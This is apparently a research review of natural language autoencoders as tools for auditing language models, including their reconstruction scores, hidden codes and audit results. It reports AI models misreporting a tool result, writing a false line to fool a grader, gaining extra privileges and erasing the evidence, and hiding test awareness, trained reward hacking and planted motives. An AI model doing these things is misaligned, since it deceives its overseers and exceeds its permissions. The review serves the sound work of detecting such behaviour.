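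But the judge can check only claims about the text and what is likely to follow it. Claims about the model's inner state, which an auditor most needs to verify, don't affect the reward. The error rates from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have the same limit. Nobody has measured how often an NLA is wrong when it reports that a model suspects it is being tested.

### Why auditors read only parts of a transcript

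For Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, not counting the warm start. The FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes more steps than the last.

More training doesn't always produce a better tool for audits. On Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing found that all their test scores improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a math problem or to reveal the period in which a book was written.

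Running a trained NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Explaining each token of a 10,000-token transcript requires generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond roughly that length, and transcripts in real audits are often longer. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts to examine and can miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail someone, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response. The NLA detected Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested less often than Opus 4.6 openly stated it, apparently because those statements took up only a small part of each response.

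Bazzani and Mossing reduce the number of explanations needed by averaging the activations of neighboring tokens and explaining the average. With windows of 64 tokens, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 explanations instead of 10,000. Averaging made a planted secret word harder to find, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the model's reply, but it made invented data easier to detect as long as the window was no longer than the invented passage. An auditor who doesn't know how long a suspicious passage is may have to try several window lengths, which offsets some of the reduction in explanations.

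## Does a good reconstruction score show that an explanation is true?

According to Anthropic's post for general readers, it is hard to tell whether an explanation of an activation is good because nobody knows in advance what the activation contains. An NLA therefore relies on its reconstruction score. A high score means that the text carried much of the information in the activation, but the plain meaning of the text may still be false.

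### Words as signals

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, as a selector and predictor do, so they can develop a similar private code, which only the jointly trained reconstructor can decode. Just as a selector can signal a digit through the position of a pixel, a verbalizer could signal a forest by writing "market". If the verbalizer happens to write "market" slightly more often for stories set in forests, training can turn that into a rule, as with the periods in the beer reviews. The pair would then reconstruct forest activations well, but a person reading the explanation would think the story was set in a market.

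A private code is harder to establish in an NLA's words than in pixels. A pixel's position has no meaning until two networks are trained to share one, whereas both halves of an NLA start as language models that already connect the word "forest" with forests. The warm start strengthens that connection, and the penalty on unusual wording discourages departures from it. An NLA also has to convey much more than a selector, which only has to indicate which of a few answers is right and can do that with a single signal. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has to convey the direction of a list of 3,584 numbers, so a code for everything in it would need a large vocabulary of false words.

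An explanation can also score well while omitting what an auditor cares about, because that may be only a small part of the activation. If a suspicion of being tested accounted for 1 percent of the variance in a model's activations, an NLA that never mentioned it could still reach an FVE of 0.99.

### Rewording the explanations

If the exact wording of an explanation carried a code, rewording it would destroy the code and lower the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the snippets in their explanations, paraphrased them and translated them into French, then gave the altered versions to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. It fell much more when they rewrote explanations to remove contradictions or compressed them to two or three sentences. Those changes also remove information, so they don't treat the larger drop as clear evidence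 of a code.

They conclude that their NLAs show little sign of hidden signaling, but they think much longer training would probably lead to it. The garbled early runs had already shown that the FVE can rise while the text becomes unreadable. The writing quality of their explanations declined steadily during training.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports similar tests on a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its explanations kept 89 percent of their reconstruction score after paraphrasing and 83 percent after some words were replaced with synonyms. They kept 37 percent after their words were shuffled and 4 percent after their content words were masked. The score therefore depends on what the explanations mean rather than on their exact phrasing.

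These tests can expose a code hidden in an explanation's phrasing, but they are much less effective when the code is in its claims. A French translation of "the story takes place at a market" still puts the story at a market. If the reconstructor has learned to treat markets as forests, the translation probably leaves the code intact.

### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto therefore changed the claims themselves. A language model edits one specific claim in an explanation, for example by replacing one university with another, and leaves everything else as it was. The reconstructor then rebuilds the activation from both versions. The score is

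*r* = (similarity to the true activation − similarity to unrelated activations) / (1 − similarity to unrelated activations)

so it is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers *r* by more than a threshold, such as 0.05. If the original explanation scored 0.84 and the edited one 0.83, the claim would not be grounded, because the reconstruction is nearly as good with the false university as with the original one.

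The released NLA's explanations scored 0.84 on ordinary web text, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1 percent were grounded at the 0.05 threshold. The share was 4.2 percent at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6 percent at 0.10.

These figures are lower bounds, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control that used a topic known to be in the activation, the topic could be detected from the reconstruction score only 28 percent of the time. If the claim test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7 or 8 percent at the middle threshold. This estimate is rough because the control worked differently, but even at that share, the score wouldn't support most specific claims.

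The result also depends on careful editing. One language model Dingeto tried as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68.4 percent of cases. Most of its other edits also rewrote the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. The editor Dingeto used for the final figures made valid edits in 99.3 percent of cases.

Much of the detail was probably missing from the activations. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover information from single activations. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered specific facts about 6 percent of the time and the general subject about 18 percent. A verbalizer that has to write specific sentences about an activation with few specifics in it will invent some, and the reconstructor can learn to ignore them. A high score for the whole explanation then gives an auditor almost no evidence about whether its names,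 numbers and quotations are correct.

### False words that carry real information

Nobody knows exactly what an activation from web text contains, so Dingeto also built artificial stories from templates, each with one name, place, object, activity and ending. Small language models learned to predict these stories, and Dingeto trained an NLA on activations taken after the object but before the activity. These activations can't contain the activity or ending because the model hasn't read them yet.

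In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's explanation scored 0.94 and made the following claims.

| Detail | True value | Explanation | Drop in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The name is the only true claim in the explanation, but changing it barely affects the reconstruction, which depends on the false claims about the place, the object and the activity. The word "paint" matters most, although it describes something the model has not read yet. It must therefore convey something else about the activation that the reconstructor has learned to decode.

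Codes of this kind appeared in all five standard training runs, three on these stories and two on a second template about a marketplace. For the details involved, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbalizer's explanations. This is the same idea as EVAL-X, the independent evaluator for selections. The grounded share of the details that carried codes fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to the new reconstructor being less accurate overall. Another independent reconstructor, trained on differently worded sentences, gave nearly the same results.

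The stories make codes easier to form than ordinary text would, because each detail has at most 20 possible values and every explanation follows the same pattern. The five runs show that standard training can produce private codes without any reward for secrecy, but they don't show how common such codes are in NLAs for large models. An auditor can look for these codes with an independent reconstructor, but a reconstructor trained on the same verbalizer's explanations could learn the same code.

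### Training the target to be readable

Dingeto tried to repair the NLA by rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences, which changed what the measure counted. A separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. Another attempt trained the target to produce activations closer to their reconstructions. This erased the details that the reconstructor couldn't recover, and new probes could no longer find them.

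The approach that worked, RECAP, changes the target's training in a different way. Small linear networks, called heads, read the target's activations and try to predict facts that the developer has chosen in advance. Training minimizes

loss = language-modeling loss + *w* × prediction loss of the heads

where *w* sets how much the heads matter. The target learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. The correct answers come from the text, so the target can't lower this loss by discarding the facts.

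In the artificial stories, new probes then recovered the chosen facts every time, and the target's language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. In explanations from new NLAs trained on these targets, the chosen facts were correct almost every time, and none of the five runs produced a code. The explanation for the story about Mia included the forest and the compass, and changing either word lowered the score by more than 0.3.

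Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to track which had appeared recently. When a new NLA's explanation included a claim that one of these words had appeared, the claim was correct 44 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. When a probe was set to find as many of the words as the NLA did, about 80 percent of its detections were correct, so the NLA's explanations included only part of the information in the activation.

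Dingeto therefore recommends checking the NLA's claims with a probe. On Pythia-160M, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.97 when the model was trained with RECAP, compared with 0.82 without it. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with whichever false word gives the best reconstruction score. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the adversary's choice lowered it by only 0.022, so anyone relying on the score would have little chance of noticing. The probe on the RECAP model still detected these substitutions with an AUC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

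RECAP protects only the facts chosen in advance, which limits its use in audits. For words outside the chosen list, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. A developer would have to anticipate the fault and have correct answers to train on, which is easy for a word in a text and much harder for a hidden goal. An auditor also can't add RECAP to a finished model without training the model further. Even when RECAP was part of training, most of its benefit disappeared within 250 steps of later training without the heads, although using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it.

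A readable fact may also have no effect on the model's behavior. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen content, the behavior barely changed. In the hospital example, RECAP could make the broken bone readable even though the network bases its diagnosis on the X-ray machine.

### Two codebooks with the same score

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that an explanation means what it appears to mean. A toy model shows why. It has two activations, one that occurs when the model suspects a test and one that occurs when it doesn't.

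| Activation | First NLA writes | Second NLA writes | Both rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | "suspects a test" | "suspects nothing" | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | "suspects nothing" | "suspects a test" | (0.6, −0.8) |

The second NLA's verbalizer swaps the two phrases, so an auditor who used it would be wrong every time. Its reconstructor swaps them back, so both NLAs have the same squared error of 0.08 on each activation. Guessing the average activation, (0.7, 0.1), would give an error of 0.50, so both have an FVE of 1 − 0.08/0.50 = 0.84.

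The proof applies this idea to any one-to-one exchange of texts, σ. The new verbalizer writes σ(*z*) wherever the old one wrote *z*, and the new reconstructor reverses the exchange before it reads the text. For an activation *h*, the result is

R( σ⁻¹( σ( V(*h*) ) ) ) = R( V(*h*) )

where V is the original verbalizer and R the original reconstructor. The rebuilt activation is the same, and so is every score that depends only on it. But a person who reads the texts in plain English now gets different claims.

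The proof covers every conceivable swap, including many that training would be very unlikely to reach. The penalty on unusual wording, which is separate from the reconstruction score, would discourage a complete swap if the warm start had taught the verbalizer the normal meanings. But the penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm start whether or not the warm start was accurate. The experiment in which editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed a rhyme suggests that the reconstructor gives at least some words their ordinary meaning. Denamganaï acknowledges that explanations with good reconstruction scores may also tend to be true in the NLAs that training actually produces.

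In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested what happens when the warm-start data is false. They asked Claude to write false statements related to each text and used these to warm-start a natural language autoencoder (NLA). For an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote a text that traced the craft to Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Zhang and Turner then trained this NLA and a normal one in the same way.

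| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction (FVE) between the two NLAs but left a tenfold gap in plausibility, so comparing them by FVE alone would miss that difference.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to write only false statements, and that word may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph of each normal summary, which is about the final word, reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this explanation. The second is that the false statements may have varied with the texts in a regular way, so that the reconstructor could recover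 the real subject from them. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe, and normal NLAs for larger models make more accurate claims.

### Recognizing a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction score shows only that the explanation lets the reconstructor identify the right activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. A false description can be enough to identify something. For example, a visitor told to look for "the haunted house on the corner" can find the right house even though no house is haunted.

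Šekrst and Geld also object that the reconstructor that scores an NLA's explanations was trained on those explanations. In the experiment about the capital of Texas, by contrast, the model's own answer tested the explanation. They compare the NLA to people who sincerely give reasons for their actions that psychologists can show were not the real causes.

A successful reconstruction still has some value despite their argument. A description that picks out one activation among thousands usually has to get something right, unless the explainer and reconstructor have developed a code. The practical question is how much a reader can learn from the description, and Denamganaï measured this by separating the two tasks.

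For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or what the user asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. For example, one version changed a user's request for a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Another language model, acting as judge, had to pick the true account after reading only the NLA's explanation of a single activation near the end of the conversation.

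A judge can sometimes guess the true account from its style alone. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with an explanation from another conversation and used that result as the floor:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The score is the share of rivals that the judge ranks below the true account. With explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 12 percent of the possible improvement over the floor (0.052/0.437). The next table adds results for Gemma-3-12B, which had 93 conversations, and for the same judge when given the full transcript up to that point.

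| What the judge reads | Gain, original wording | Gain, true account paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of a Qwen activation | 12% | 12.5% |
| Explanation of a Gemma activation | 26% | 25% |
| Transcript | 99.7% | 92% |

The same judge did far better when the wrong accounts came from other conversations, with a gain of 73 percent from Qwen's explanations. The explanations contained enough information for the judge to recognize a conversation, but little that could help it detect false statements about that conversation.

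The gap probably exaggerates the NLA's own failings. One activation near the end of a conversation can't hold every detail of it, and a linear probe that read the activation directly also had a gain of only 17 percent, which fell to 5 percent with paraphrased accounts. The result for transcripts was near-perfect partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that a language model could reject from the transcript. Even so, a much smaller model that checks whether one text implies another had a gain of 63 percent from the transcript, which suggests that the details were easy to find there and mostly missing from the explanations.

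Other ways of putting activations into words did no better. The judge gained 19 percent from an activation oracle for Gemma that was asked only to describe the text, and at most 7 percent from the most likely next words according to the activation. The oracle was trained on more specific questions, so this result is little evidence of how well it would do if asked about the disputed claim.

Denamganaï also checked whether private conventions explained the low gains, using a reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor turned the explanation and each account into activations, then ranked the accounts by their similarity to the explanation. If the verbalizer used private conventions, its own reconstructor should rank the accounts more accurately than one from another NLA.

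For Qwen, the partner had no advantage. For Gemma, the partner's gain was 12 percentage points higher with the original wording, which suggests some private conventions. But with paraphrased accounts the partner did 18 points worse, and Denamganaï has no explanation for the reversal. The evidence for private conventions in Gemma's NLA is mixed. Private conventions can't be the main reason for the low gains, because Qwen's NLA also had low gains and showed no sign of them.

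### A cause that the transcript doesn't show

An auditor can find out what a conversation was about by reading it, so an NLA would be more useful for facts that the transcript doesn't show, such as why the model gave an answer. Denamganaï tested one such fact with multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning.

Suppose a model answers B without a hint, but answers D when the prompt adds a hint that a Stanford professor favors D. In a matching control, the hint says the professor favors B, and the model answers B as it would have anyway. Both transcripts show a hint followed by the answer it recommends, so only the run without a hint shows that the hint changed the answer in the first case but not the second. The judge had to decide from the explanation whether the hint had caused the answer.

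In this test, hints that change an answer always point to a wrong option, while the model's own answers are often right. A judge that knows the subject could therefore take a shortcut and blame the hint whenever the recommended answer is wrong. To rule this out, Denamganaï also scored the judges on questions where every hint pointed to a wrong option, so that knowing the right answer didn't help.

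Linear probes distinguished the cases on two sets of questions, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, so the activations contained some of the relevant information. But none of the 465 NLA explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. They described the question, its subject and the fact that an answer was due. No judge that relied on explanations had a gain above 8 percent.

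The explanations clearly left out information that the probe found. The comparison covers only one position in the text, just before the answer, and the hint might appear in an NLA's explanations of other positions. Denamganaï also chose that position because the probe worked best there for Qwen, so the comparison favors the probe. But an auditor who read only these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that a hint had affected anything.

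### When more training makes the explanations less useful

A score that doesn't guarantee truth can still be useful if better scores usually come with better explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that they do. As the FVE rose during training, explanations for three Claude models became better at revealing known facts on five tests, though some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 percent for Opus 4.6 on one test. FVE was less useful for comparing different NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests, perhaps because the models differ.

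Bazzani and Mossing built tests that are closer to an auditor's work. In one, Qwen3-8B had to identify a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. It was more accurate when it read a few NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. The explanations therefore contained true information that the model had but didn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, could infer much more from the text alone, so the result doesn't show that the information was hidden from every reader.

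They also combined their reward for verifiable claims with a verbalizer that received activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier positions. Most test scores rose, but the reward made the NLA less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the target's activations, possibly because the reward favors claims the text supports and an injected concept is absent from the text.

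Bazzani and Mossing found that, on average across 12 runs of 500 rounds each, the NLAs got worse on math methods and book periods after the first 100 rounds. The NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but stopped improving at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused an answer.

The researchers suggest that some information useful to an auditor contributes little to rebuilding the activation. An explanation has limited space, so further training may replace a remark about the method with a quotation from the problem. Another possible reason the hint test stalled is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï used probes and found some such information, but in different models and at a different position.

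Bazzani and Mossing recommend evaluating NLAs on a wide range of tasks with known answers. In their runs, the version from round 500 had the best reconstruction but did worse on two of the tests than versions from around round 100.

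## Have trained explainers found hidden behaviour in audits?

Auditors can use an explainer to suggest why a model behaved oddly, to confirm a suspected cause, or to conclude that nothing is wrong. Scores on test tasks don't establish how well it serves any of these purposes, because investigators can find a real fault through an explanation full of false details and learn nothing new from an accurate one. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits of several Claude models, and some of the published cases include evidence other than the explanations.

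### Faults that nobody had planted

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over a conversation in which an English message that mentioned vodka got a Russian reply. Even before the word "vodka" appeared, the explanations described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In all five conversations they examined next, each with a switch to a different language, the explanations named the coming language well before the model used it and hardly ever named other foreign languages.

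This early fixation made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They later found such examples in the training data. This is good evidence because the examples exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the fault.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the code tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

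The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks an activation down into a few recurring patterns. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still processing the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the feature for the tool's 92. The graph confirms where the answer came from, but it doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive.

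The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The NLA explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's output never mentioned a grader.

Anyone who read the code could see that the line was false. The NLA's explanation also gave a motive, which is harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar reasoning in their random-number experiment, but with a different model (Opus 4.6) and task, so that experiment can't confirm why Mythos Preview wrote the false line.

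Bazzani and Mossing describe two similar findings. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. NLAs also revealed cases during Claude Opus 4.8's training in which the model seemed to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned one.

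### Could someone have guessed the cause?

Anthropic's researchers recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, so it matters how hard those hypotheses are to find without an NLA. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviors from the NLA paper, but not their causes. Both models had finished training before the NLA paper came out. Each model listed its five best explanations, and the researchers repeated this ten times. The table shows how often the cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses.

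| Behavior | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Misreporting a tool's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer against its own working | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Still, an auditor could probably have got the idea to check for mistranslated training examples from a chatbot. In the last case, the idea didn't even come from the NLA. Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 when its own calculations gave 24, and before they used the NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that it had memorized a wrong answer.

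An NLA may be more useful for choosing among guesses, or for searching many transcripts for something nobody thought to look for. Karvonen and colleagues accept its use for searching but note that this differs from explaining a particular behavior.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and auditors normally learn of its suspicion only if it writes it down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But an NLA explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

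Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured such suspicions by running the NLA on the activations of 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. An automated grader read the explanations, and a transcript counted as "aware" if at least one of the 50 referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model's output never mentioned a suspicion. The rate of stated suspicion exceeded 5 percent only on the blackmail test. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's post for general readers.

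| Transcripts from Opus 4.6 | NLA-measured awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | under 1% |

The 4 percent represents two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat it as a rough noise level, but with so few transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. A rate just above 5 percent on an evaluation is therefore hard to tell from noise, while 26 percent is clearly higher.

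Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers had no correct answers to check the measure against. They used three manipulations that should raise or lower the model's suspicion, and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

| Manipulation | Change in the measure | Other possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use evaluations instead of real conversations | Generally higher on evaluations | The two kinds of text differ in many ways |
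| Add or subtract a "testing" direction in the activations | Rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations | The NLA may describe the added direction even if it isn't a belief |
| Rewrite prompts to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations | The rewriting removes cues that the NLA could itself interpret |

The "testing" direction is the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that says the model is being tested and its activations on a matched prompt that doesn't. The rewriting turned a multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, into a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. Several differences in the rewriting experiment were within the range of noise.

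Together, the manipulations are good evidence that the measure responds to signs of a test. They are weaker evidence that the model itself had concluded it was being tested, because the NLA could have inferred this from the same signs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely with an NLA than with a follow-up question to the model, because an NLA receives only one activation and not the whole conversation. The grader also counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness of being tested. GPQA is a science benchmark, and a model could recognize the style of its questions without believing it was being tested.

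The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they don't measure how often the model believed it was in a test. If each explanation had a 0.1 percent chance of a false mention, reading 50 per transcript would flag about 5 percent of transcripts, and reading 500 would flag about 39 percent. The percentages can also be too low. In the blackmail test, even the explanations of tokens next to a stated suspicion didn't mention it. The researchers therefore use the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

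Knowing that a model represents its situation as a test also doesn't show how it would behave otherwise. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card's finding that suppressing the model's representations of testing modestly increased some misaligned behavior, particularly cooperation with harmful requests. The model may behave worse when it detects no sign of a test. Or, as the card also suggests, these representations may help it recognize misuse, including in real conversations.

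### Looking for a planted motive

Anthropic has also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit its reward model, which is a network that scores a model's responses during training. Claude was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

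The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the target and, depending on the run, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. It had to list the target's odd habits and find their common cause. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, and a report counted as a success only if it established that the target had learned that its habits matched documented biases of reward models.

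The rubric gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which an earlier version had undervalued. Two researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. They used the same reports to tune and check the grader, so that agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones.

Anthropic reports that when auditing agents had no access to the target's training data, those with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of runs. Those without one succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply and found an explanation that linked the habit to known reward-model biases.

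When the agent could search only the pretraining data, which included the synthetic documents, it often found them almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. The agent did worse when it could search all the training data, apparently because it assumed the fault came from later training and looked there. In that condition, the NLA raised the success rate.

SAEs didn't reliably help, with or without training data. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers trained both tools on general data without the synthetic documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so its weights already held what the target had learned from those documents. An NLA would have the same advantage in a real audit. The comparison therefore shows which tool was more useful here, but not which is better at reading an activation.

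The NLA agents didn't find significantly more of the individual habits. Their advantage was in connecting a habit to its cause.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, but it doesn't include Anthropic's NLAs, which were published later. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right.

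The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without access to activations. The tool used another language model to write many text openings, which the target continued outside the usual chat format.

Tools that read or alter activations helped with some models and not others. Some targets had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Among those given the weaker training against confession, five such tools averaged 46.9 percent, compared with 40.2 percent for conversation alone. With the stronger training, the same tools did 3.5 percentage points worse than conversation. The reward-model target had also learned from documents about its biases, so it may be one of the easier kinds to audit.

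Activation oracles were among the best of these five tools. On one model that was secretly skeptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 14 out of 16, and SAEs raised it to 8. But two tools that only prompt the target reached 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence, so a tool can reveal the right information without improving the audit. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. An SAE revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

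### Compared with reading the transcript

An explainer should also give an auditor information that isn't in the transcript. Denamganaï proves that when a conversation determines a fact, an explanation of an activation can't provide more information about that fact than the conversation does. Any advantage has to come from facts about the model, such as why it gave an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on naturally occurring behavior. Two of the four researchers, Ong and Kantamneni, were also lead authors of the NLA paper. An agent searched responses to real prompts for surprising behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function's output in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in one of 30.

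The researchers then gave a language model the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior substantially. Some of these predictors could also call an explainer up to five times. The table shows AUCs for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
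| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Opus 4.8 did no better with more calls or more tokens per call, or after another Claude model searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

The NLA explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but they stated the causal link between the two for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior. They also misled the predictor in one case, where the user hadn't named a Twitch channel and Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

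Overall, the NLA made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

This result is compatible with the success with the planted motive. A planted secret can stand out in an explanation because it appears nowhere in the prompt. In the prompt-editing test, the cause was already in the prompt, and the predictor had to work out which part mattered. The test also barred predictors from steering the target, because that would have come close to running the experiment. An auditor can use an NLA to steer the target, as in the rhyme experiment. Bazzani and Mossing cite the result as a sign that activations may contain little information about what a model would do under different conditions.

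### When an explainer finds nothing

An audit can show that a fault exists, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that there is none. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden motive like the planted one, and an NLA audit would detect such a motive 13 percent of the time. If the audit finds nothing, the auditor's estimate should fall only to 8.8 percent, even if the audit never raises a false alarm. Five clean audits would lower it to about 5 percent if they were independent.

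Audits that use the same NLA are unlikely to be independent. For the planted motive, the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through often named individual biases but didn't mention reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used that later layer for the NLAs in their main tests. An auditor who used it would probably have missed the motive, however many times they repeated the audit.

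### What system cards do with these tools

In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features in its alignment assessment. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues wrote in an Anthropic blog post that the company frequently used such tools for its system cards. Their paper gives the June card for Claude Mythos 5 as an example. In that card, Anthropic used interpretability tools to address questions with no known answer, such as whether the model silently suspected it was being tested or reasoned about its grader. Most of the examples came with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

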